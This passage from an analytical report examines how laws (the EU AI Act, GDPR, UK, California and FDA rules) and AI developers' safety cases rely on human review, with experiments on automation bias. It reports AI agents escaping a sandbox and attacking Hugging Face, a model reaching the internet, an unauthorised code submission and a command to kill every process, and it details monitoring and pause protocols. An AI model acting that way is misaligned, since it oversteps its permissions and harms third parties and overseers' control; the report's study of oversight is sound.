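Condition (a) depends on the task being minor and needs no overseer, while condition (c) explicitly refers to review. For example, software might compare a teacher's marks with her earlier marking and flag a possible inconsistency. The software may affect the final mark only if somebody properly reviews what it flagged, and that review allows it to avoid the high-risk requirements.

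Condition (d) also depends on a person, but less openly. The act's recitals give the translation of initial documents as an example of preparatory work. An asylum official who decides a case from a translated file may not be able to protect the applicant from a translation error. If the translation is fluent and the official can't read the original, nothing on the page may show that a sentence has lost its "not". The official's skill at judging asylum claims can't substitute for detecting the error.

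A system that qualifies for the exception escapes the high-risk requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight (Article 14). A system can therefore qualify under condition (c) because a person reviews its output, and then lose the requirement that makes the review effective. Laux and Ruschemeier identify this as a gap in protection, since a person who is supposed to treat the output only as support may follow it anyway, and the act sets no standard for the reviewer's role or for checking that the review happened. They propose that providers should have to address automation bias in their self-assessment before they may use the exception. This would make providers consider the problem, but Laux and Ruschemeier accept that only research could show whether it would reduce the risk.

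An AI system that falls under Annex III is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning that it uses their data to evaluate personal characteristics such as their reliability or performance at work. This keeps many tools for ranking job applicants or borrowers out of the exception. The law firm Freshfields reports that the Commission's draft guidelines also restrict the exception for AI agents that work together. A component may stay outside the high-risk class only if it is genuinely separable, has a procedural or preparatory function, and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

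Providers decide for themselves whether they meet the conditions. They must document their assessment before marketing the system, give it to a national authority on request, and register the system in an EU database. The European Union kept these duties in the Omnibus but shortened the registration form, removing the summary of why the system was not high-risk. Authorities can still request the full reasoning, but outsiders using the database have less information to judge whether a system actually receives "proper human review".

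### Decisions that a person must share

Data protection law also eases its rules when a person is involved. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person affected explicitly consents. The organisation needs none of these grounds when a person genuinely takes part in the decision.

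Lawmakers wrote Article 22 partly to catch errors, but also to spare people from having a machine alone decide important matters in their lives. Human involvement can therefore satisfy the rule without making decisions more accurate, so an organisation can't treat compliance as evidence that its reviewers find mistakes.

The EU Court of Justice held in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21) that producing a credit score could itself be an automated decision, even though a bank made the final choice about the loan. SCHUFA is a German credit agency whose scores banks used when deciding on loans. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the test is whether the later decision rested decisively on the automated result. A decision can meet this test even if the person responsible had both the formal and the practical power to decide otherwise.

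This involves assessing how much the score actually shaped the outcome, which goes further than checking whether a loan officer has an override button. It is also hard to prove. A loan officer who follows the score in 99 cases out of 100 may be copying it, or she may be examining each case carefully and finding that the score is nearly always right. An auditor can distinguish the two by looking at the cases in which the score was wrong, but a good scoring system produces few of those. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible for an outsider to prove that a human really made a decision.

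Baum and Laux also warn that complying with the AI Act does not settle how the GDPR applies. A bank could train its overseers, warn them about automation bias and give them authority, and its loan decisions might still rest decisively on the score. Baum and Laux attribute part of the difference to the kind of human involvement each law calls for. Lawyers widely read Article 22 of the GDPR as requiring a human in the loop, while Baum and Laux place the overseer in Article 14 of the AI Act on the loop. A manager who watches a dashboard and vetoes one loan in a thousand might be a good overseer under Article 14 while contributing nothing to the other 999 decisions.

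The United Kingdom has rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. If the involvement is meaningful, the special restrictions on automated decisions do not apply, and neither do the associated safeguards, such as the right to obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Approving decisions without reviewing them is not meaningful involvement, but the act sets no minimum rate at which a reviewer must find errors.

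Regulations that California's privacy agency completed in September 2025 define human involvement more concretely. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. If the person meets these conditions, the business does not have to notify people about the technology, let them opt out in some cases or explain how it works. Because the reviewer must actually analyse the output, a business would find rubber-stamping harder to defend. However, the conditions do not include a minimum rate of catching errors, so a reviewer who analyses every file and misses most of the errors would still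 qualify.

### Software that a clinician can check

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts certain software from medical device regulation if health professionals can independently review the basis for each of its recommendations. This condition is meant to keep them from relying primarily on the software when they diagnose or treat a patient. Manufacturers of qualifying software do not need the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review it as a device before sale.

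The exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, so a program that looks for bleeding in head scans remains a device even though a radiologist can inspect every scan. A program that suggests drugs from a patient's records and cites the relevant guidelines might qualify, because the doctor can compare the suggestion with the guideline. The statutory test is what the software enables and what its maker intends, not whether the doctor makes that comparison at the end of a long clinic.

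The FDA recognised this difficulty in its 2022 guidance, which says that software for time-critical decisions does not qualify, because a clinician under pressure may have no time to review the basis for a recommendation and is more prone to automation bias. Few other AI rules take the available time into account. In January 2026 the FDA loosened another part of its guidance. It no longer intends to enforce device requirements against some software that offers a single recommendation, where only one is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. A single recommendation may be the most useful output in such a case, but it gives the clinician no listed alternative that might prompt a second thought.

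The rules differ in what they require of the human overseer and in what they ease in return, but none sets a minimum standard for how well the overseer must catch errors.

| Rule | What the person must be able to do | What the rule eases | Evidence of performance required |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(2) | Understand, monitor, interpret, override and stop the system, with competence, training, authority and support | Nothing | No set measure, though oversight must be effective |
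| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Confirm a biometric match separately from a second person | Nothing | None |
| AI Act, Article 6(3)(c) | Carry out "proper human review" | High-risk requirements, including Article 14 | None, but the provider documents its own assessment |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Contribute enough that the decision does not rest decisively on the automated result | Restrictions on solely automated decisions | No set measure, but courts can examine the result's actual influence |
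| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Take a meaningful part in the decision | Restrictions and safeguards for solely automated decisions | None |
| US Cures Act exemption | Independently review the basis for a recommendation | Regulation as a medical device | None on whether clinicians catch errors |
| California privacy regulations | Interpret and analyse the output, and change the decision | Duties on notice, opting out and explanation | None on whether the analysis finds errors |

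### Standards and the Spanish guide

Technical standards could supply what the AI Act leaves out. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. For Article 14, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight. It was still in development in December 2025, according to the human oversight guide from AESIA (2025), the Spanish AI supervisory authority. In July 2026, lawmakers cited the delay to standards when they postponed the high-risk duties. The international bodies ISO and IEC have been working on a separate document, ISO/IEC 42105, but they conceived it as guidance, so it would not set a level of performance that organisations must reach.

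Laux and Ruschemeier want the European standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with evidence on all the relevant biases, including the tendency to reject good advice from a machine. They say the "gold standard" could be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias. But they doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would impose such an expensive requirement on every high-risk system, so they suggest a checklist of known causes and remedies instead. A checklist would be cheaper, but it would show only that a deployer had taken recommended precautions, and the deployer's overseers might still miss important errors.

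AESIA's guide is not binding, but it goes further towards measurement. It recommends that providers build in a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs and the deployer records how its staff respond. Deployers can use these seeded errors to train overseers and to evaluate them before the system goes into service. In one of the guide's examples, an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values. The doctor has to notice the problem, mark the dose as wrong and enter the correct one, so the exercise covers several links at once.

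The guide allows forced errors only in test environments, because a deliberate mistake in live use could harm someone. The test data and cases should match those the system will handle in real use. But matching the data does not recreate working conditions, because a doctor who knows about the test may look harder than usual. Boeing's simulator test also failed to recreate real conditions, because it left out the accompanying warnings.

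AESIA also usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk systems. It is wary of relying on a person to reverse actions afterwards, because harm to people's rights may be hard to undo. This differs from Baum and Laux's reading of Article 14. AESIA's preference makes sense for an insulin dose, since a correction after the injection may come too late. But requiring approval for every output also creates more routine approvals, and AESIA accepts in its guide that there are often too many actions for a person to approve each one.

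Elsewhere the guide endorses response credit in general terms. It advises that, other things being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more demanding the checks and governance should be. This implies that a system under closer oversight may need less checking. Less checking is reasonable if the overseer catches errors, and a deployer can use the forced error mode to find out whether they do. But the guide sets no pass mark and no minimum number of test errors, and it does not tie the amount of checking to the result. A deployer could run the test, find that its doctors missed half of the wrong doses, and still have done what the guide recommends.

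## Where do AI developers' safety arguments rely on human review?

AI developers also decide, largely for themselves, how much to rely on people to catch errors. In 2026 two of the largest, OpenAI and Anthropic, published documents explaining why they considered it safe to train and use their models. Such explanations can form part of a safety case, a kind of argument with a history in safety-critical industries (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well as deployment, so a company should also be able to explain why a model is safe enough to train.

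### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim about a particular use. Suppose a company claims that its coding agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, will make no more than 20 damaging changes to the company's systems this year. The company divides this into smaller claims: the agent will attempt at most 100 damaging changes, monitoring software will flag 90 of them, and engineers will stop 81 of those 90. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as test results, logs of past use, or a trial with the engineers who will review the flagged changes.

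If these numbers hold, 19 damaging changes get through and the claim is true. If the engineers stop only half of the changes the software flags, 55 get through and the case fails, even if the evidence about the agent and the software is flawless.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In such runs, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi was unsure whether OpenAI's guidelines would be enough, but thought they would go far beyond present practice if fully implemented.

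### What happens if the person does nothing

Many AI assistants ask the user to approve each sensitive action. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that this is not enough for a model that works alone for hours or days, because each action can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to a result the user would never have approved. OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence and can pause the session and alert the user if it finds signs that the model is crossing a limit. The user then examines the record and may let the model continue if the alarm was false.

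Once the monitor has paused a session, the model stays paused if the user does nothing, so safety no longer depends on the user reacting quickly. The remaining danger is that the user resumes the session too readily. Users who assigned the task presumably want it finished, so they may not have the "fitting intentions" that Sterz and colleagues require of an overseer.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the missed ones as low severity. One of the missed actions was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill in its computing environment, which timed out before it ran. OpenAI does not explain whether it rated that command by what happened or by what could have happened. It also does not report a detection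 rate, response time, number of alerts, or any measure of how well users judged the sessions they examined.

People have a more demanding task in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), an August post about training and testing. Automated detectors inspect the model's internal activity and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The post mentions no automatic pause at this point, so the activity apparently continues until someone stops it.

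OpenAI's September guidelines reduce the dependence on human review. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they propose a system that alerts an on-call person and can automatically pause a training run before it causes harm. The Chinese outlet IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that the pause should take effect if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time. This protects against a responder who is asleep or away, but not against one who acknowledges the alert and then misjudges it.

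OpenAI no longer relies on a person to decide whether to stop work when a model in training reaches the internet. Under the measures it published in November, work stops automatically if monitoring detects such a breach, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

People also decide whether a run may go ahead. IT之家 reports that under the September guidelines, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case, and each would have a veto. The performance reviews of the managers in charge of the run would cover its safety case and any incident response, which gives them a reason to resist pressure to continue. But the senior managers reviewing the safety case judge an argument about the model, so they can miss a problem that its evidence does not reveal.

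OpenAI dropped the planned release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. The decision is evidence that people at the company can stop a product when tests reveal a problem, but it doesn't indicate how often they would approve an unsafe model whose test results looked good.

### One alarm, link by link

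OpenAI's statements from August to November support an argument that if a model breaks out of its test environment during training, the company will stop it before it does serious harm. The table matches the evidence for this argument to the steps between a failure and its correction. The figures come from OpenAI's August post and two accounts of its later statements, Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* and IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

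| Link | What OpenAI has reported | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring covers the activity | A requirement for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol model | Stated policy |
| Software flags the breach | An alert in a replay of one past incident, and a flag within 15 minutes in a real one | Two cases, no detection rate |
| A person starts to review the alert | Review began 3 minutes after the flag in the real incident | One case |
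| The person understands it | Teams have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false | Assumption |
| The person decides to pause | OpenAI expects a pause if doubt remains | Rule, with no measure of compliance |
| The pause takes effect | A central control stops further model output within 35 seconds of an order | Company figure |
| The pause comes in time | In the replay, the alert came more than 30 hours before the worst harm | One slow incident |

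The replay used recorded activity from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. With the new monitoring in place, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. In the actual attack, the agents breached Hugging Face's systems more than 30 hours after that point. This is useful evidence that the software can detect an attack of this kind. However, OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the attack, so the replay is weaker evidence about failures that nobody has seen before. The replay also didn't test whether a responder would have made the right decision after the alert.

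These accounts give human response times only for the real incident, in September. A model in training gained access to the internet, the software flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a responder began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Those 18 minutes don't include the time the responder needed to understand the problem and stop the run. One quick response is also weak evidence of how quickly people would respond to several alarms at once during the night.

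OpenAI's targets allow much longer. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after monitoring flags a concern, and the teams then have 30 minutes to assess the most serious alerts. Including 35 seconds for the stop, the whole response could take just over an hour. In the Hugging Face replay, a team that used its full 30 minutes would still have had more than 29 hours to spare.

Other harms happen faster. In July OpenAI reported that its model had made an unauthorised code submission to a public project. OpenAI withdrew it quickly, but several participants had already seen and used the code. The 35-second control similarly stops further output but does not undo what the model has already done. But because OpenAI built the control into the infrastructure that runs the models, it does not depend on each research project having a working off switch.

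Of the steps in human review, understanding the alert has the least evidence behind it. OpenAI's rule helps by making a pause the default when the teams are unsure. But a team that confidently mistakes a true alert for a false one will still let the activity continue, and OpenAI's August post does not report how often responders dismiss true alerts.

Whether a safety argument can count on responders to catch errors probably depends on how many false alerts they see. Suppose software monitors 100,000 sessions a day, of which 10 contain a serious violation. It flags 9 of those 10, along with 0.1% of the harmless sessions. Responders receive about 109 alerts a day, and about one in 12 is real. At 20 minutes per alert, reviewing them takes about 36 hours of work. If the software flags 1% of harmless sessions instead, the work rises to about 336 hours a day, and a small team would have to rush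 or leave alerts unread.

The September guidelines call for monitoring with a high detection rate (recall), and a more sensitive detector usually raises more false alarms. OpenAI's automated investigators should filter out many of these before they reach a person. In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers, but it gave no comparable figure for the number of responders or the alerts they handle.

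### What people add to an automated monitor

In OpenAI's arrangement, software detects violations and human responders handle the cases it escalates. The responders can't raise the detection rate above the software's, because they never see what it fails to flag. Suppose the software flags 90% of violations and the responders pause 95% of those. Together they stop 85.5%, whereas the software would stop 90% if it paused every flagged run itself.

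The responders therefore make it slightly less likely that a violation leads to a pause, but they also keep false alarms from halting research, which lets the company use a more sensitive detector than it otherwise could. A safety case can reasonably give them credit for this, though much less than if they found violations themselves. To justify that smaller credit, it only has to show that responders rarely dismiss a true alert.

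A safety argument relies more on the people who respond to alerts when a run continues by default. If the run instead pauses automatically when an alert goes unanswered, the argument relies on people only for the alerts they answer.

### Anthropic's evidence about the model itself

Anthropic's published arguments rely more on what its models are able and inclined to do. Its *2025 pilot risk report* drew on tests of Claude Opus 4's capabilities, monitoring data, and alignment audits, which look for signs that a model has goals its developer did not intend. The company also set conditions under which the same argument would cover later models. It found Claude Opus 4.1 met them, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did not.

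Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, makes a similar comparison. Anthropic had assessed an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, as posing very low alignment risk. It reported that Opus 5 was not more capable overall and showed no new concerning alignment properties. Comparing models this way avoids repeating the whole analysis. But if the earlier argument took any credit for human reviewers, the comparison also assumes they will catch the new model's errors as reliably as the old one's.

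In a 2026 risk assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it used the model heavily for coding and other work inside the company. Anthropic did not believe the model had dangerous, coherent goals or could deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence. Its summary of current safeguards lists internal monitoring, security controls and alignment audits. The list does not separate what people do from what software does, or mention engineers reviewing code before they merge it into the company's shared code.

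Engineers may well do such reviews, and an argument that took credit for them would rely on people more than OpenAI's alarm does. An engineer reviewing a routine change has no alarm pointing to an error, so the argument would need a detection rate for ordinary code review.

### Why developers use several layers

Both companies combine safeguards. OpenAI's main reason, given in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), is that when one layer fails, another may prevent the harm, limit it, or alert people who can intervene. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face attack that it should not rely on sandboxes alone. In its July post, it adds that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do in real use.

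OpenAI changes the balance between layers of protection as a model moves from training into use. During training, it is less certain of the model's alignment (how reliably the model behaves as intended), so it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring. Employees who use the model for practical work need to give it wider access, which makes strict isolation impractical, so OpenAI then relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. At each stage, it assesses whether the combined protections are sufficient. That assessment can be sound, but it shows how much of the safety depends on people only if the assessors also work out what would happen without them.

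Layers add less protection if they make the same mistakes, as with the two people who check a biometric match. If three layers each miss 10% of violations and fail independently, 1 in 1,000 violations gets through. If a shared weakness makes all three fail together in 2% of cases, at least 20 in 1,000 get through.

AI developers increasingly use models to check other models, so they have particular reason to worry about weaknesses the models share. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of an earlier Anthropic assessment, objects that the evaluators came largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It concludes that some of the verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, but not that the model is unsafe. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models.

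Human review could be a valuable extra safeguard here, because people may make different mistakes from the software. It helps less if responders see only the software's account of an incident, since they may then repeat its errors. Responders who examine the original record are more likely to notice what the software misinterpreted, but under OpenAI's August rule they have 30 minutes to do it.

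## How well do people catch errors when they review AI recommendations?

Researchers in medicine and education have measured how well people catch errors in AI recommendations. In a typical experiment, a person sees an AI recommendation that may be wrong and then gives their own answer. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) cautions that this kind of review depends on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which they don't always do.

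A radiologist who gives the right diagnosis after seeing wrong advice has noticed the error, understood it and decided to overrule it. The experiments test these steps together, so a wrong diagnosis doesn't show which one failed. A radiologist who noticed the error but didn't speak up counts as having missed it.

Human factors researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later documented it among doctors using advisory software, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. Experiments with AI have since measured the effect.

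### Three experiments with clinicians

According to the review, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues gives the clearest estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw a suggested rating for each image and believed it came from a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, so that the radiologists would trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

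When the AI's suggestion was right, all groups of radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 46% of the time and inexperienced ones only 20%. The inexperienced radiologists rejected right suggestions about as often as they corrected wrong ones. The figures for wrong suggestions may understate how often radiologists suspected an error, because BI-RADS has several categories and a radiologist who rejects a wrong suggestion can still pick another wrong category.

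*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when an AI system gets worse during use. Thirty doctors and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told participants that the AI system was 96% accurate, then lowered its accuracy every ten sounds, from 90% to 60%, 50% and zero. For the last ten sounds, the on-screen image also came from a different recording than the audio, as a further sign of a malfunction.

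Participants classified about 81% of the first ten sounds correctly. Only one of the ten recommendations was wrong, so they would have scored 90% by accepting all of them. They must have rejected between 10% and 21% of the correct recommendations, depending on how many participants caught the error.

In the last ten trials, every recommendation was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so each correct classification was a caught error. Participants caught 58% of the errors, compared with the 50% they would have caught by tossing a coin. Half of the participants had classified each sound before they saw the advice. Their first answers did not get significantly worse during the experiment, but their performance fell after they saw the wrong recommendations. Afterwards, 6 of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers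 asked directly about changes, 18 did.

Researchers in Beijing got much better results with knee scans. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals each checked 200 MRI scans for a torn ligament, once with an AI diagnosis and once without, at least two weeks apart. Before starting, they learned how accurate the AI system had been in earlier tests and saw examples of its mistakes. The screen also showed how reliable each AI diagnosis was likely to be.

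The AI diagnosis was wrong in about 9% of the 8,000 readings. Clinicians gave the right diagnosis in 67% of those cases, and they rejected fewer than 1% of the correct AI diagnoses. With the system, clinicians were 96% accurate, compared with 91% for the system alone and 87% for clinicians alone.

Wrong AI diagnoses still misled some clinicians. Clinicians working alone were right in 77% of the cases that the AI system got wrong, ten percentage points more than when they saw its answer. In 132 readings, a clinician who had been right alone gave a wrong diagnosis after seeing a wrong one from the system. These readings made up nearly half of all the mistakes clinicians made with AI. The system's correct diagnoses had a larger effect, turning 833 wrong answers into right ones.

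The knee study also shows why an assessor can't estimate a detection rate from a clinician's general accuracy, since scans that were difficult for the AI system tended to be difficult for people too. Clinicians working alone misread 12% of the scans the system got right and 23% of those it got wrong.

| Experiment | Share of recommendations that were wrong | Wrong ones corrected | Right ones rejected |
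|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced radiologists | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Mammograms, moderately experienced radiologists | 30% | 25% | 19% |
| Mammograms, very experienced radiologists | 30% | 46% | 18% |
| Heart sounds, first ten | 10% | Not reported | 10–21% |
| Heart sounds, last ten | 100% | 58% | None to reject |
| Knee scans | 9% | 67% | 0.7% |

Several differences could explain why the clinicians reading knee scans did so well. They knew more about the system's weaknesses, and they reviewed mistakes the system had actually made. In the other two experiments, the researchers chose which recommendations would be wrong, so the errors may not resemble those of a real product. The tasks also differ in difficulty, and the participants in the heart study rated their own skill at listening to hearts as only average.

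Schlicker and colleagues propose two definitions of successful oversight: the person and the AI system together outperform the system alone, or they do no worse than the person alone. The knee clinicians met both standards. Participants did worse than the system alone on the first ten heart sounds. On the rest, they outperformed the system but did worse than people working without it. The researchers note a similar pattern in Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis of experiments on people working with AI.

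Response credit depends mainly on whether the person improves on the system alone, but many medical trials measure whether the system helps the doctor. According to Knowable Magazine, an analysis of 43 clinical trials concluded that colonoscopies with AI support reveal more polyps than conventional ones. This is good evidence for using the software, but it does not show how often doctors catch polyps the software overlooks, because polyps that both miss are not counted. A hospital could reasonably buy the software on this evidence, but the evidence would not justify accepting a less accurate version on the grounds that a doctor is watching the screen.

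### Ability and willingness to object

An overseer who catches few errors may be unable to tell them from correct outputs, or may see the difference but be reluctant to report it. Langer and colleagues use signal detection theory to separate these two causes. They call the ability to detect errors "sensitivity", and the tendency to report an error at a given level of evidence "response bias".

Suppose each output gives a reviewer some degree of doubt. Wrong outputs cause more doubt on average, but some wrong ones look fine and some correct ones look odd, so the two groups overlap. The reviewer objects whenever her doubt passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average doubt for wrong outputs and the average for correct ones, in standard deviations. If doubt follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, then

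d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false override rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. For a reviewer who catches 70% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of correct outputs, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.05) is −1.64, so d′ is about 2.17.

If she becomes more reluctant to object but judges just as well, her threshold rises and d′ stays at 2.17. If her detection rate falls to 50% (z = 0), for example, her false override rate must fall to about 1.5% (z = −2.17). She catches fewer errors because she demands stronger evidence before she objects, so the detection rate alone can't show whether she has become worse at finding them.

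Whether her reluctance is a problem depends on the consequences of each kind of error. In the earlier example of 10,000 outputs, she would now miss 100 errors instead of 60 but introduce about 147 instead of 490. The total falls from 550 to 247, which is still more than the 200 errors the system would make without her. But if a missed error can kill someone, the 40 extra misses may matter far more than the 343 mistakes she avoids.

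Two reviewers can also have the same overall accuracy but make different kinds of mistakes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) raises this concern about two kinds of AI support, one that recommends an answer and one that helps a person evaluate a hypothesis. When the AI helps evaluate a hypothesis, the pattern of a person's errors should mainly reflect their own threshold for accepting evidence. A developer that compares only accuracy could choose the version whose users miss the more dangerous errors.

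Signal detection also helps an employer choose a remedy. A reviewer with a low d′ needs a clearer image, more information or more time. If her threshold is too high for the harm at stake, her employer can change what it tells her about the consequences of each kind of mistake.

An experiment with Greek teachers came close to isolating willingness. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers one piece of student work each, with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was always wrong, as the work deserved either 8 or 2. The researchers randomly told teachers that either a colleague or an AI system had given the mark. They also supplied a checklist showing which of the student's five answers were correct, so the error was easy to find.

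When the suggested mark was too low, teachers ended up an average of 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought the suggestion came from a colleague and 1.6 points if they thought it came from AI. After adjusting for differences such as subject and county, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased the gap by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the suggested mark was too high, the gap was larger, at 1.8 to 1.9 points, but the label made no statistically significant difference.

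Every teacher could work out the fair mark from the checklist, so the label probably affected how willing they were to change a low mark. But the teachers rated the supposed AI grader as less capable than the supposed colleague, though the difference was smaller when the mark was harsh. Goulas and colleagues suggest that the teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. The teachers gave these ratings after grading the work, so the ratings are only suggestive evidence of why they deferred.

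The experiment shows that professionals may leave an error partly uncorrected even when the answer is in front of them. It measured how far teachers moved the mark, but not what share of them noticed the error. It can't provide a d′, because no teacher saw a correct mark that they might have wrongly changed.

People also reject good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians frequently dismiss accurate AI recommendations in favour of their first impressions, and may accept wrong ones that fit what they already believe. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, partly because they were overconfident in their own information. Telling these people to trust the system less, in order to counter automation bias, would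 probably make their decisions worse.

### Why people miss rare errors more often

When errors are rare, most of a reviewer's doubts are false alarms. If she wants to make as few mistakes as possible, she should therefore demand stronger evidence before she objects. Signal detection theory gives the best threshold. With error prevalence p, she should object only when the evidence favours an error by more than

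((1 − p) / p) × (harm of a false override / harm of a missed error)

When accepting a wrong output is as harmful as rejecting a correct one, the best threshold depends on how many outputs are wrong. If half are wrong, a reviewer should reject an output whenever the evidence favours an error at all. If 2% are wrong, she should reject it only when the evidence favours an error by more than 49 to 1. The table shows how a reviewer with a d′ of 2.17 would perform if she always used the best threshold for equal harms.

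| Error prevalence | Detection rate | False override rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 14% |
| 10% | 53% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 24% | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | 9% | 0.02% |

Her ability is the same in every row. When 2% of outputs are wrong, she would leave 172 errors in 10,000 outputs, compared with 200 if nobody reviewed them. She catches fewer than a quarter of the errors. If an assessor had measured her detection rate in a test where half the outputs were wrong, they would have expected her to catch 86%.

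Giving more weight to missed errors offsets part of this effect. If a missed error is ten times as harmful as a false override, the best threshold at 2% prevalence gives a detection rate of about 64% and a false override rate of 3.5%. A hospital that wants its radiologists to catch rare errors therefore has to accept more unnecessary second scans. If managers criticise radiologists for every unnecessary scan, they give them a reason to raise their thresholds again.

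Real reviewers may also become less able to spot errors. Schlicker and colleagues note that staying vigilant is especially hard when a system has previously performed flawlessly. Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026) go further in *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, arguing that human factors research shows people fail to detect errors in highly reliable systems because they grow complacent and pay less attention. If inattention lowered the reluctant reviewer's d′ from 2.17 to 1.5 while her false override rate stayed at 1.5%, she would catch 25% of errors instead of 50%.

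Experience with a good system can have a similar effect. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026) describes Nicolas Spatola's experiments on different forms of AI assistance. People came to rely more on systems that gave direct answers than on those that helped them deliberate. When a system that gave direct answers later gave wrong guidance, people who relied on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. In the fact-checking experiment, people also put in less effort when the AI system expressed confidence, which saves time when the system is right but means that confident mistakes get the least scrutiny.

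Few experiments test how well people catch errors when errors are rare. If only 2% of outputs are wrong, people have to review about 5,000 outputs for researchers to observe 100 errors, so most researchers make errors common. In the three experiments with clinicians, between 9% and 100% of the recommendations were wrong. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, gave nine radiologists 20 brain scans, half of which contained at least one false AI finding. Such tests probably overstate how often people would catch errors from a system that is wrong once in a hundred cases.

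None of the three experiments with clinicians shows how large the difference is. Errors became more common during the heart study, but always in the same order, so the researchers could not separate the effect of prevalence from the effects of fatigue or growing familiarity. Laboratory tests can also make overseers look worse than they are. A doctor in a clinic can talk to the patient and order another test, and she has to answer for the outcome. But she may also be tired or short of time, and an assessor can't assume that these influences cancel out.

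### Remedies for automation bias

One popular remedy is to make reviewers form their own view before they see the AI recommendation. In 2021 Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported that such "cognitive forcing" can reduce over-reliance. Schlicker and colleagues tested it by having half of their participants classify each heart sound before seeing the recommendation, and found that it did not improve performance overall. When every recommendation was wrong, participants who had committed to an answer first caught 52% of the errors, while those who saw the advice straight away caught 65%.

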